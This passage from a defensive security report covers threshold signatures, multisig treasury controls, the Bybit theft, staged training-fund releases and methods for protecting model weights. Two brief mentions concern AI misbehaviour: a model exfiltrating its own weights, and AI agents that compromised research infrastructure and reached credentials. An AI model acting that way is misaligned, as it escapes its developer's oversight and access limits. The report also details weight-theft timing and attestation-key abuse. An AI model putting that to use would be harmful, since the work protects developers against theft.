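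5. The device combines the commitments into one group commitment, 100 × 14⁴ × 9 × 64⁹ = 30. It hashes this with the public key and the order to get the challenge. Suppose that is 5.
6. Each signer computes a partial signature: first nonce + second nonce × binding factor + weight × share × challenge. The weights are 10 and 8, as before. Holder 1 gets 3 + 5 × 4 + 10 × 11 × 5 = 573, or 12 modulo 17. Holder 3 gets 6 + 2 × 9 + 8 × 2 × 5 = 104, or 2.
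7. The coordinator adds the partial signatures, 12 + 2 = 14. The finished signature is the pair (30, 14).

To check the signature, a bank or ledger calculates 8¹⁴ and 30 × 72⁵ modulo 103. Both equal 34, so the signature is valid. The nonces and binding factors combine to give 13, and a lone signer with the key 7 and the nonce 13 would have got the same result: 13 + 5 × 7 = 48, which is 14 modulo 17. Real versions follow the same steps but use numbers of about 76 digits or more, and points on an elliptic curve instead of powers of 8.

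The nonces hide the shares, so each device must delete them after one use. Suppose a lone signer with the key 7 uses the nonce 13 twice, working modulo 17. A challenge of 5 gives the answer 13 + 5 × 7 = 48, or 14, and a challenge of 6 gives 13 + 6 × 7 = 55, or 4. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives −10, which is 7 modulo 17, the signer's key.

The binding factor prevents a subtler attack that worked against some earlier schemes. A dishonest signer could open many signing sessions at once and combine the honest signers' partial signatures into a signature on an order they had never seen. In FROST, changing the order or any commitment changes the binding factors, so a partial signature made for one order cannot be used for another.

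One uncooperative signer can still stop the process. If holder 3 sends 5 instead of 2, the sum is 17, which is 0 modulo 17, and the check fails. The coordinator can then test each partial signature against public values. Holder 3's correct value would give 8² = 64, but 8⁵ is 14 modulo 103, so the fault is holder 3's. The group can try again with holder 2 instead. FROST has no built-in way to identify a signer who doesn't reply. It also doesn't resist quantum computers.

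### Which method suits a training fund?

| | Multisig | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| What enforces the threshold | The account's software counts signatures | Too few shares can't produce a valid signature |
| Who can see which holders signed | Anyone who can read the account's records | Only the participants, unless they keep a log |
| Replacing a holder | New account, or an edit to the list of members | New shares of the same key; the old ones must go |
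| What an auditor can confirm | Which keys approved each payment | That some quorum approved it |
| Where it works | Accounts that can count signatures | Almost anywhere that accepts the matching ordinary signature |

The difference in records matters most for training funds. If a 3-of-5 group sends $100 million to the wrong company, an auditor will want to know who approved it. A multisig account shows which three holders signed, while a threshold signature could have come from any of the ten possible groups of three. Holders can fix this by also signing a log entry with their individual keys, but someone has to enforce that step.

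Hiding the signers can be an advantage, because a criminal who knows which three people usually sign knows whom to threaten. A developer can get most of this benefit by keeping a multisig's records private, so multisig seems the better choice for a fund whose bank or ledger supports it.

Both methods can authorize things other than payments. A server can reject any software update that lacks a 3-of-5 signature, which stops an engineer acting alone from installing code on the machines that hold the weights. An HSM can withhold a data key until it receives a signed order that specifies the model, the receiving server and an expiry time. This is weaker than threshold decryption because the HSM still holds the whole wrapping key.

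The signed message must contain all the important details. OpenZeppelin's *The Notorious Bug Digest 9* describes a flaw in a system where signers approved an action but not the rules that would apply to it, so whoever submitted the signatures could pick weaker rules.

### The Bybit theft

A payment order can carry valid signatures even if the signers misunderstood it. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion this way on 21 February 2025. The theft is the main real-world test of joint approval for large payments. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes it to North Korea.

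Bybit kept the money in an offline wallet controlled by a Safe multisig. According to Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack*, any three of six holders could approve a payment. The attackers targeted the web page, supplied by Safe, where the holders prepared and reviewed transactions, and didn't steal any of the holders' keys. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), citing Safe's account, reports that the attackers compromised a Safe developer's laptop and hijacked cloud login sessions to get around multi-factor authentication. They worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

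Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out what the altered page did. It behaved normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. For them, it did the following:

1. It displayed what looked like a routine transfer.
2. When a signer went to approve the transfer, the page set the real order aside and sent a different one to the signer's wallet.
3. After the signer approved it, the page put the original order back and attached the signature from the false one.
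4. The next signer saw the same routine transfer, and the process repeated.

The false order gave the attackers control of Bybit's account without moving any money. They changed its operation type from 0, the value for a normal payment, to 1, which made the account run a program at an address they had chosen, with the account's own powers. The program had a function labelled "transfer", but it only overwrote the record of which code controlled the account. Once the order went through, the attackers' code controlled the account and they needed no more signatures. They took 401,347 ether and other assets. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the total at $1.46 billion.

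Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last of the three to sign, 30 minutes before the emergency call. Cyfrin reports that he checked the page's web address and the transfer's destination, and both looked right. Zhou admitted that he did not fully check the details on a separate hardware wallet, which showed the false order.

More careful checking might not have helped much. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) argues that most users would find it nearly impossible to spot the change in raw code, and recommends a standard that lets wallets show transactions in plain language. Rivas and colleagues point out that Bybit had legitimately signed a transaction with the same operation type a month earlier, so even a signer who noticed that the type was 1 might still have signed.

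Requiring all six holders to sign would only have shown the same false page to three more people. A threshold signature wouldn't have helped either, because FROST signers also receive the order from someone else. Connolly and colleagues recommend that each signer check the order before signing, but that check is only as reliable as the display or software used for it. One signer who decoded the order with separate software on a separate computer would have added more protection than three extra signers using Safe's page.

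A higher approval threshold also failed to prevent a theft in September 2026. On the Liquid Network, 15 signers hold the bitcoin that backs the network's tokens, and 11 signers must approve each withdrawal. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that an attacker created about 4,000 unbacked tokens and exchanged them for about 4,000 bitcoin within 36 minutes. The signers approved the withdrawal because their shared software treated the tokens as valid. Blockstream, a company involved in the network, said nobody had compromised its signing keys.

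### Payees, limits and delays

Banks have long combined joint approval with other controls. Under dual control, one employee enters a payment and another releases it. The bank can also reject payees that aren't on an approved list, cap each employee's payments and hold unusual payments until someone confirms them by phone. Because the bank is an outside institution, a company's own staff have a harder time bypassing these rules. But like any approval software, they fail if one person at the company can add users and change limits alone.

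Approved payees are especially useful for training funds because a training run has perhaps a dozen suppliers, while a cryptocurrency exchange has to pay millions of customers at addresses it has never seen before. An account that can only make plain transfers to approved suppliers would have rejected Bybit's false order. Rivas and colleagues similarly suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler account program that can't run outside code. Adding a supplier or changing its bank details should require at least as many approvals as a payment, because a fraudster could use either change to redirect payments.

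Spending limits don't stop every harmful transaction. A limit on the amount would not have stopped the one that Bybit's key holders signed, because its amount was zero. A limit on each payment also does little without a limit on the total over time, since a manager who can approve $1 million alone can do so a hundred times.

Organisations often let one person make routine payments so that a quorum doesn't have to approve every bill. Bittensor recommends giving an operations key a few narrow powers, which don't include transferring funds. A broader exception can defeat the quorum requirement. CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026) describes a Safe multisig with an add-on that let certain addresses act with a single signature. An attacker apparently used the add-on to take $6.45 million without the quorum's approval.

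A delay between the last approval and the payment gives people time to notice a mistake. When someone moves a whole Bittensor account to a new key, the network waits about five days, during which the real owner can dispute the move. Drift, a trading platform on the Solana network, had no such delay. It lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026, according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026). BlockSec, a security firm, found that the attacker had induced two of the five members of Drift's security council to sign orders in advance, and those two signatures were enough to hand over control of the platform.

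Approvals should also expire. An ordinary Solana transaction expires after about a minute, but the attacker used a feature that keeps signed transactions valid indefinitely, according to QuillAudits, another security firm. This let the attacker collect signatures days before using them. Drift replaced most of the council's signers on 27 March, and within three days the attacker had prepared the same attack against the new group.

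Some shared treasuries combine several of these controls. Mina, a cryptocurrency network that is not specific to AI, has designed one in which each funding request goes through four stages of about two weeks each: submission, discussion, voting and a cooling-off period. zkSecurity, which audited the design in 2026, reports that larger requests need more support, rising from 51% to 70% of the votes cast for or against. The treasury can pay out a grant in parts, and a committee can pause everything in an emergency, for example if any three of its five members agree. The network has about 280,000 accounts, but the auditors found that two large holders had enough voting power to meet the turnout requirement for a small request on their own, and six could meet it for the largest.

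Software can apply all these rules automatically, but that makes it a target. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports on the largest theft on record, a place previously held by Bybit's. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* explains that an exchange like Binance uses one system both to check withdrawals against its policies and to sign them. Analysts concluded that this system had signed for the attackers, who took most of the money in about 20 minutes. A training fund's policy checker should therefore be able to block payments but not sign them.

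Partners helped Binance freeze close to $3 billion of the stolen funds within a day, which shows why it is useful to hold money in a form that someone can freeze. A developer that pays its suppliers in dollars has little reason to keep a training fund in cryptocurrency. It can ask a bank to require several signatures for a payment, or have its own system require them before the payment instruction reaches the bank. In the second case, nobody at the company should be able to instruct the bank directly.

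### A $500 million run in five tranches

Suppose a developer sets aside $500 million for a training run and releases it in five tranches of $100 million. (The figures and rules here are only an illustration.) The money sits in a reserve account with these rules:

- The account pays only suppliers on an approved list.
- Each tranche needs signatures from three of five holders.
- No more than $100 million can leave in any 30 days.
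- Payment follows 72 hours after the third signature, and any two holders can cancel it before then.
- Changing a rule or adding a supplier takes four holders and 14 days.

Before each tranche, reviewers confirm that the supplier received the last payment, that it delivered the computing power it charged for, and that the run is still worth continuing. They then send the holders the payment order and their findings. Each holder compares the two on their own device, using different software from the other holders.

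One wrongful approval now exposes at most $100 million. Without the 30-day limit, someone who had fooled the holders could have them sign all five tranches in an afternoon. The last rule is equally important, because if three holders could raise the limit immediately, someone could trick them into raising it and then into releasing all $500 million.

Staging payments does not make the individual approvals more reliable. If each approval has an independent 1% chance of being wrongful, a single $500 million payment has an expected loss of $5 million. Five payments of $100 million have the same expected loss, or $4.9 million if the developer stops after the first theft. Staging raises the chance of losing something from 1% to 4.9%, but it lowers the chance of losing $200 million or more from 1% to 0.1%, and the developer can avoid a loss that large by stopping before a second theft.

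The holders' errors may not be independent from one payment to the next. If a tampered page fools them in March, it will probably fool them again in April, and the thief could take the whole $500 million one tranche at a time. The holders' signatures can't prevent this, but a reviewer can by phoning the supplier to ask whether March's payment arrived. The reviewer must call a number they already had, because one printed on an invoice may belong to the thief.

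Smaller tranches would expose less money at a time, but holders who sign a payment every week may stop reading what they sign. More approvals also mean more chances for delay. Given the 0.86% chance calculated earlier that a release lacks a quorum, there is about a 4.2% chance that at least one of the five releases is late. Expensive chips may then sit idle while the developer looks for a third signer. Starting each review a few weeks early would remove most of this risk.

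Key holders can also refuse to sign for bad reasons, or lose their keys. Cooney, a lawyer writing about multisig treasuries, proposes making each holder the trustee of a separate trust under Guernsey law. Holders would have a legal duty to act carefully and protect their keys, and an independent "enforcer" could remove and replace any who failed to do so. This would give a developer a remedy against a negligent holder, though a court case would come too late to help a training run.

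### Why the contract needs the same signatures

Holding back a tranche saves money only if the developer doesn't already owe it, and large buyers of computing power often owe the money in advance. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes a confidential prospectus in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

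Anthropic's agreement with Amazon requires it to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 or pay the difference, according to Mint's *Explained*. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. The minimum is about 15 times Anthropic's entire spending on computing in 2025, which Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) puts at $7.33 billion.

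If one executive signs a contract committing the developer to the whole $500 million on the first day, and the key holders later refuse to pay the third tranche, the developer is in default and still owes the supplier $300 million. Requiring the holders' signatures would still stop someone from paying an impostor, but the executive had already decided to spend the money by signing the contract.

The quorum therefore has to approve the contract before anyone signs it, and the contract has to let the developer cancel. Anthropic's agreement with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, is largely cancellable with 90 days' notice. On similar terms, a developer that decided to stop a $500 million run costing $50 million a month would still owe about $150 million. A right to cancel at each tranche would reduce that amount, but suppliers may charge more for it or prefer another customer. Anthropic told investors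 that it expects demand for AI to outrun the supply of computing power, so a developer may not be able to insist on such terms.

An internal rule that contracts need the quorum's signatures may not be enough, because courts in many countries will enforce a contract if the executive who signed it appeared to have the authority to do so. The developer's board should adopt the rule, and the developer should also tell its suppliers in writing that it is bound only by contracts with those signatures.

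No frontier developer has publicly said it holds training money in a multisig account or releases it through threshold signatures. They presumably use ordinary bank controls and board approvals, but they don't publish the details. The closest documented case of staged release is Amazon's agreement to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in tranches of $5 billion, each conditional on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. This condition protects the lender and rewards Anthropic for expanding. A review before each tranche would instead give the key holders a chance to stop.

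Bittensor's guide shows that teams on an AI network can run a joint treasury with existing software. A frontier developer, however, may not have a separate training fund to protect. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The company treats that computing power as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers. To release money for a training run in stages, a developer like this would first have to give the run its own budget and decide how to charge it for chips that train a model at night and serve customers during the day.

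## How can weights be protected while a model is running?

A language model generates each token by multiplying numbers that represent the text so far by its weights, layer after layer. Ordinary chips can do this arithmetic only on unencrypted numbers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, concludes that running a model requires full access to its decrypted weights. Ordinary training also requires this access because it repeatedly changes the weights.

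A split key protects the stored copies of the weights and the act of unlocking them, but not the unlocked copy, which may stay in a server's memory for months. To protect that copy, a developer has to control which software gets the key, who can read the server's memory and how much data can leave.

### Enclaves and attestation

Confidential computing runs a program inside a hardware-isolated area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, switches off debugging tools that could show what the program is doing, and blocks all other software from reading the memory, including the operating system, which can normally read everything. In principle, a cloud company can rent out such a machine without being able to read the weights on it.

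The owner of the weights also has to confirm, through attestation, that the enclave is real and contains the right program. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads. Changing even one character of the program changes the measurement. The hardware signs the measurement with its own private key, and certificates from the manufacturer confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

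### Releasing a key after attestation

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an attestation-based system that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. It is for developers who need to run a confidential model on a customer's infrastructure at the customer's request. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights, lists the measurements of approved software and specifies the evidence the hardware must supply. The model's builder and a custodian both sign it. The custodian operates a key broker, a server that holds the model's key and controls its release.

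When a customer's server needs the weights, the steps run as follows:

1. The program in the server's enclave asks the broker for a challenge, a value that the broker will accept only once.
2. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. The processor signs a statement that ties together the challenge, the software's measurement and the temporary public key. If the manifest requires it, the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model supplies evidence too.
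3. The broker checks the signatures and the manufacturer's certificates, and makes sure that nobody has revoked them. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just issued and that the measurement is on the approved list.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, which is known as sealing it, and sends it to the enclave. If anything doesn't match, it sends no key.
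5. The enclave unseals the key, decrypts the weights and starts work. It has to renew its authorization at set intervals. If the authorization lapses, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

The challenge stops an attacker from replaying evidence that the server produced before someone tampered with the server. The temporary key protects against an attacker whose machine passes on evidence from an uncompromised one, because the attacker would receive a sealed key that only the uncompromised machine's enclave can open.

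The renewal rule lets the builder withdraw a model only if the enclave's software obeys it. The software must erase the readable weights as well as the key, because a program that has already loaded the weights no longer needs the key. In the Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE cautions that a program marking the key as wiped doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory.

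Siddique also tried the public example. The broker released the key for an approved measurement but refused to release it for a changed one because that measurement wasn't on the manifest's list. However, the example ran without an enclave, and both the attestation evidence and the key were made up.

The public test suite, which Siddique calls a self-test rather than a certification, has 91 checks in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the signatures on manifests, the decision to release a key, what happens after the release, and models derived from the original. The software passes all of them, which is good evidence that its logic follows the specification. However, the checks use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs, so they can't show whether a real chip keeps the weights secret.

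OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. This is better evidence that the exchange works on real hardware, but it comes from the company that designed the scheme. A developer would still have to test the machines it plans to use.

### Who decides what to approve

An approved measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the program can export the weights, every attested copy can too. Somebody therefore has to read the source code before approving it, then confirm that the compiled program comes from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source separately and compare the results. OPAQUE reports that two independent builds of its software kit matched across 5,948 files.

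Even well-audited software has flaws. An enclave must accept prompts from strangers, and a mistake in the code that reads them could let an attacker run commands inside the enclave, where the weights are. After the developer fixes such a flaw, it must remove the old version from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, which will still pass attestation, and exploit the flaw to get the weights.

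The approved list is a target because anyone who can edit it can decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, adds themselves to the key's policy and decrypts the file without attacking an enclave.

A quorum would work well for approving the builder's signature. The Weight Custody Manifest already requires two signatures, and a developer that worries about its own executives could also require approval from three of its five key holders. The key holders would have to act only when the software changes, not every time a server restarts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed enclave program could load many different models and would rarely need changing.

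The signatures don't constrain someone who controls the broker, because the broker holds the key and could release it without checking the manifest. A developer can run the broker on its own machine, which keeps out the cloud company's administrators but not the developer's own. The developer can also run the broker inside an enclave, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's two highest security levels effectively require. Another option is threshold decryption, in which several brokers each check the attestation before supplying a partial result.

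### From the processor to the GPU

Most confidential computing began on CPUs, but a large model does nearly all its arithmetic on GPUs or similar accelerators. The weights must stay unreadable as they move from the CPU to the accelerator.

Some accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, can isolate and encrypt their own data. In one arrangement, the key goes straight to the accelerator, and the host processor only passes along encrypted weights that it can't read. In another, an enclave on the host decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so the owner has to trust two enclaves. If an accelerator lacks these features, the developer can reserve it for the host's enclave, but the weights then travel between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not completely secure.

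Corvex (2026), a company that rents out AI infrastructure, sells a service that combines an Intel enclave on the host with Nvidia's confidential mode on the GPU. It claims that readable weights exist only in the GPU's protected memory, which would prevent attackers from stealing them from the host's memory. But Thiergart and colleagues point out in their draft standard for Level 5 that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on the host's enclave to isolate memory and verify code. A flaw in the host's processor could therefore undermine the GPU's protection.

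They also describe an attack that checking signatures on code doesn't prevent. An attacker who can choose the order of operations on the accelerator may be able to combine harmless, properly approved ones to get the weights out. For example, a harmless copying operation could move weights into the area reserved for finished text. A developer could allow only larger blocks of operations that it has checked in combination. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator itself verifies the sequence of tasks, and the owner doesn't have to trust the host processor.

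The largest models are harder to protect because they don't fit on one chip. The 64 accelerators recommended for Kimi K3 constantly exchange data, and an attacker could tap any cable between them. CoreWeave, a cloud company, announced plans in October 2026 to extend Nvidia's protection across processors, GPUs and the fast links between them, starting with selected systems that use Nvidia's new Rubin chips. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda drawn from interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, found a substantial gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and systems in production.

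### People who can touch the machine

Enclaves protect best against attackers who come in over a network. An attacker who can handle the hardware can also try cold-boot and side-channel attacks, or tamper with a part before it reaches the data centre. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE acknowledges that its standard doesn't solve the problem. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

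The worst outcome is the theft of a chip's attestation key. With it, an attacker can sign a statement that an ordinary computer is an approved enclave. The statement answers a fresh challenge, contains a measurement on the approved list and has a valid signature, so the broker seals the model's key to a computer that the attacker can read. No cryptographic check can distinguish a signature made by the chip from one made with a stolen copy of its key. A developer can reduce the risk by accepting evidence only from chips that it has recorded and keeps in guarded rooms.

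Weights are much harder to protect when the model runs on a customer's premises, where the customer may have unlimited time alone with the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for more research on tamper-proofing before enclaves have to withstand people with unsupervised physical access. The same weakness affects proposals for chips that enforce rules on their own use, such as those in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). For now, a developer that sends a frontier model's weights to a customer's premises has to trust the customer to some extent, whatever the attestation shows.

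A secure weight module would be a more ambitious option. Gekker and colleagues describe it as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware for protecting weights. The people they consulted ranked it eighth among the most important priorities in AI security, and ranked confidential computing fourth.

The module would protect weights the way a hardware security module (HSM) protects keys. It could accept prompts and return text while providing no way to read out the weights.

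A hardware security module (HSM) guards a few small keys and does brief calculations with them. A similar module for a trillion-parameter model would be far harder to build. It would need at least half a terabyte of fast memory and many powerful chips, and it would have to get rid of their heat without leaving openings for a probe. Its software could also contain a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in accelerators take years to develop, so developers have to press chip makers for them while the chips are still being designed.

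### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. In a toy version, a customer has two private inputs, 2 and 4, and a server has two weights, 3 and 5. The customer wants to compute 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26.

1. The customer chooses a secret key, 1,009, and hides each input by adding a random multiple of it. The inputs become 2 + 6 × 1,009 = 6,056 and 4 + 9 × 1,009 = 9,085.
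2. The server multiplies these by its weights and adds the results: 3 × 6,056 + 5 × 9,085 = 63,593.
3. The customer divides 63,593 by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, 26.

The server has calculated the right answer without seeing it or the inputs. This version would be easy to break, and real schemes are much more complicated. In those schemes, the server can multiply an encrypted number only a limited number of times before it has to refresh the number, which is slow.

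In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much time and memory this takes for a language model. They ran Llama3-8B, a small model with eight billion parameters, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. One Nvidia B200 GPU took 241 seconds to produce the first token of the reply, roughly 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds needed without encryption. Eight GPUs together took 43 seconds. The run needed 5,890 refreshes. The weights would have taken up 112 terabytes in the form the scheme requires, but the team compressed them to just under one terabyte.

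These results improve greatly on earlier work, and a hospital or law firm might accept such a delay to keep its records private. But Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as Llama3-8B, and its users expect replies within seconds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not ready for AI at scale, and the new measurements don't show otherwise.

Another obstacle, besides speed, is that hiding the customer's query doesn't hide the weights. In the toy example, the server could read its own weights, 3 and 5, throughout. Cerium also hides the query from the server but leaves the weights readable there, so it doesn't protect them from someone who breaks into the server to steal them.

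A developer could instead encrypt the weights and have someone else's server compute with them. The replies would be encrypted under the developer's key, so the developer would have to help decrypt each one.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. A customer can use the proof to check that the provider hasn't substituted a cheaper model, and an outside evaluator can confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets. Generating proofs takes about 72 times as much compute per GPU as running the model normally. The server that makes the proof still needs the readable weights, so FlashProve doesn't protect them from theft.

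| Method | Can the server's operator read the weights? | Can the operator read the customer's text? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential computing | No, if the chips and software hold up | No, if the customer also encrypts the text to the enclave |
| Encrypted queries, as in Cerium | Yes | No |
| FlashProve | Yes | Yes |

Of these methods, only confidential computing is designed to hide the weights from the operator and still run fast enough for a commercial service. A developer that uses it needs a second defence in case it fails.

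### Limiting how much can leave

An outbound bandwidth limit caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It doesn't matter how an intruder got in, or whether the intruder is a person or the model itself. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the logic: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. (This covers only the network, so guards still have to stop people from carrying out drives.)

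A byte is eight bits, so two terabytes of weights come to 16 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to copy them:

- At 10 gigabits per second, 16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.
- At 1 megabit per second, 16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 16,000,000 seconds, or about 185 days.

Compressing the weights first makes theft more feasible because the thief has less data to move (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026). At four bits per weight, the level RAND told defenders to plan for, the file shrinks to a quarter of its size and the theft takes about 46 days. If the thief also needs only a quarter of the weights, the time falls to about 12 days.

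| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 185 days |
| All the weights, four bits each | 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 46 days |
| A quarter of the weights, four bits each | 0.125 terabytes | 2 minutes | 12 days |

A developer should therefore set the limit according to the smallest copy worth stealing, not the size of the file on its own disks.

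The limit also has to let the model's normal output through, so it works only if that output is much smaller than the weights. Suppose a data centre serves 10,000 people at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second, and each token is four bytes. The replies total 2 million bytes, or 16 megabits, per second. At that limit, a thief who took over the whole connection could copy two terabytes in under 12 days, and the compressed half-terabyte in about three. If the data centre instead sent each person video at 5 megabits per second, it would need 50 gigabits per second, and the thief could copy the full two terabytes in just over five minutes.

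Developers can shrink the output in several ways. Text is generally easier to compress than weights, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out. If compression made the replies ten times smaller, the limit in the example could fall to 1.6 megabits per second, and stealing the half-terabyte would take 29 days instead of three. The paper also suggests that the most capable model could answer short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply outside the limit. A yes-or-no answer takes only one bit. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* suggests using separate servers for images and video, so that the machines with the main model's weights send out little data.

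A thief who uses the whole connection blocks customers' traffic, and customers will soon complain. A more patient thief could use only the spare capacity. If normal traffic fills 90% of a 1-megabit-per-second limit, copying the half-terabyte takes about 463 days. Intruders can stay hidden for years, so this delay helps only if the developer uses it to look for them.

The thief could also disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary replies to an accomplice who is a paying customer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which notes that Anthropic uses outbound limits, recommends checking that outgoing data is really the model's output. A developer might rerun some requests on a separate machine and compare the replies. The paper also proposes requiring every outgoing message to answer an incoming request. An intruder then can't send data out without an accomplice,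 whose identity the developer may have checked.

An administrator can raise a limit that exists only in software, so changing it should require several approvals. Thiergart and colleagues prefer a physical limit on the connection to the isolated systems that hold the weights. Data too large for that connection would have to travel on encrypted drives.

This would seriously inconvenience a developer that trains one model across several sites, because the sites must keep exchanging large updates. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their draft. They suggest sending the updates by drive once a day, but call the idea speculative.

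A bandwidth limit can't protect encryption keys, because a 256-bit key takes only about a quarter of a millisecond to send at 1 megabit per second. Encrypted weights often sit in ordinary cloud storage, where a thief can copy them at full speed and then wait, for years if necessary, for a chance to steal the key. A developer that relies on a bandwidth limit therefore has to keep the encrypted copies behind it as well.

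## Should keys be kept online or offline?

A thief can copy a key in a fraction of a millisecond, so a key's safety depends largely on whether a thief can reach it. An online key is always available over a network. An offline key sits on a device with no network connection, which keeps hackers away from it, but somebody has to fetch the device and carry each request to it. A developer needs both kinds because some keys are needed thousands of times a day and others only a few times a year.

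### Four ways to keep a key

The simplest arrangement is to keep the key in a file on an ordinary server. Programs can use it within microseconds, and copying the file backs it up. But an intruder who can read the file can also copy it and use the key anywhere, and other copies may turn up on discarded disks or in forgotten backups. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and reached credentials stored there.

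A networked HSM responds to requests within milliseconds. It prevents an intruder from copying the key, but it still carries out requests from any authorized server the intruder controls because it can't detect malicious intent.

How much a hardware security module (HSM) helps depends on what the key is for. Suppose an intruder controls a server for an hour and can use it to send signing requests to an HSM that allows ten a second. The intruder can get 36,000 false signatures, but no more once the developer cuts off the server, and the HSM's log shows which ones to cancel. With a copied key, the intruder could keep signing for as long as anyone accepted the key. For weights, a single request may be enough, because it releases the data key that decrypts them.

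Offline keys are usually kept in a hardware security module (HSM) or similar device inside a safe. The holders bring the device out for a ceremony, a scripted meeting at which they check a request, use the key and lock it away. A hacker can't reach the key over a network but can tamper with the request before someone carries it in, and the Bybit theft showed that an offline key can be used to sign a false order. Burglary, fire and lost access cards become the bigger dangers.

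A layered system keeps a root key offline and uses it to authorize online keys for a limited time:

1. The developer installs the root key's public half on every server that will check signatures.
2. At a ceremony, the holders use the private half to sign a certificate. It identifies an online key, what that key may approve, and when its authority begins and ends.
3. The online key signs everyday requests, with the certificate attached.
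4. A server accepts a request only if both signatures are valid, the certificate is in date and it covers that type of request.

If someone steals the online key, the holders certify a new one, and the servers can keep trusting the same root key. The thief can use the stolen key until it expires or the developer's revocation reaches every server. If nobody notices the theft, and it is equally likely to happen at any point in the key's life, the thief can use a 90-day key for an average of 45 days and a one-day key for an average of 12 hours.

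Expiry is much less useful for encryption, because an expired key can still decrypt old copies of the data. To protect weights, a developer should use short-lived keys to control which machines may request a data key, and keep the wrapping key in an HSM.

| Arrangement | Speed | Remote attack | Physical theft | Risk of loss | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server storage | Microseconds | High: an intruder can copy the key | High: any disk or backup may contain it | Low | High: replace the key everywhere and assume copies exist |
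| Networked HSM | Milliseconds | Medium: an intruder can misuse the key but not easily copy it | Low in a guarded building | Medium: needs a second HSM | Medium: cut off the intruder and check the log |
| Offline key | Hours to weeks | Low: only through what people carry in | The main danger | High: few copies, rarely tested | High: hold a ceremony and replace the key everywhere |
| Layered system | Milliseconds for online keys, hours to weeks for the root | Medium, until the online key expires | Low for online keys, as above for the root | Low for online keys, high for the root | Low for online keys, high for the root |

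### One stolen key at Microsoft

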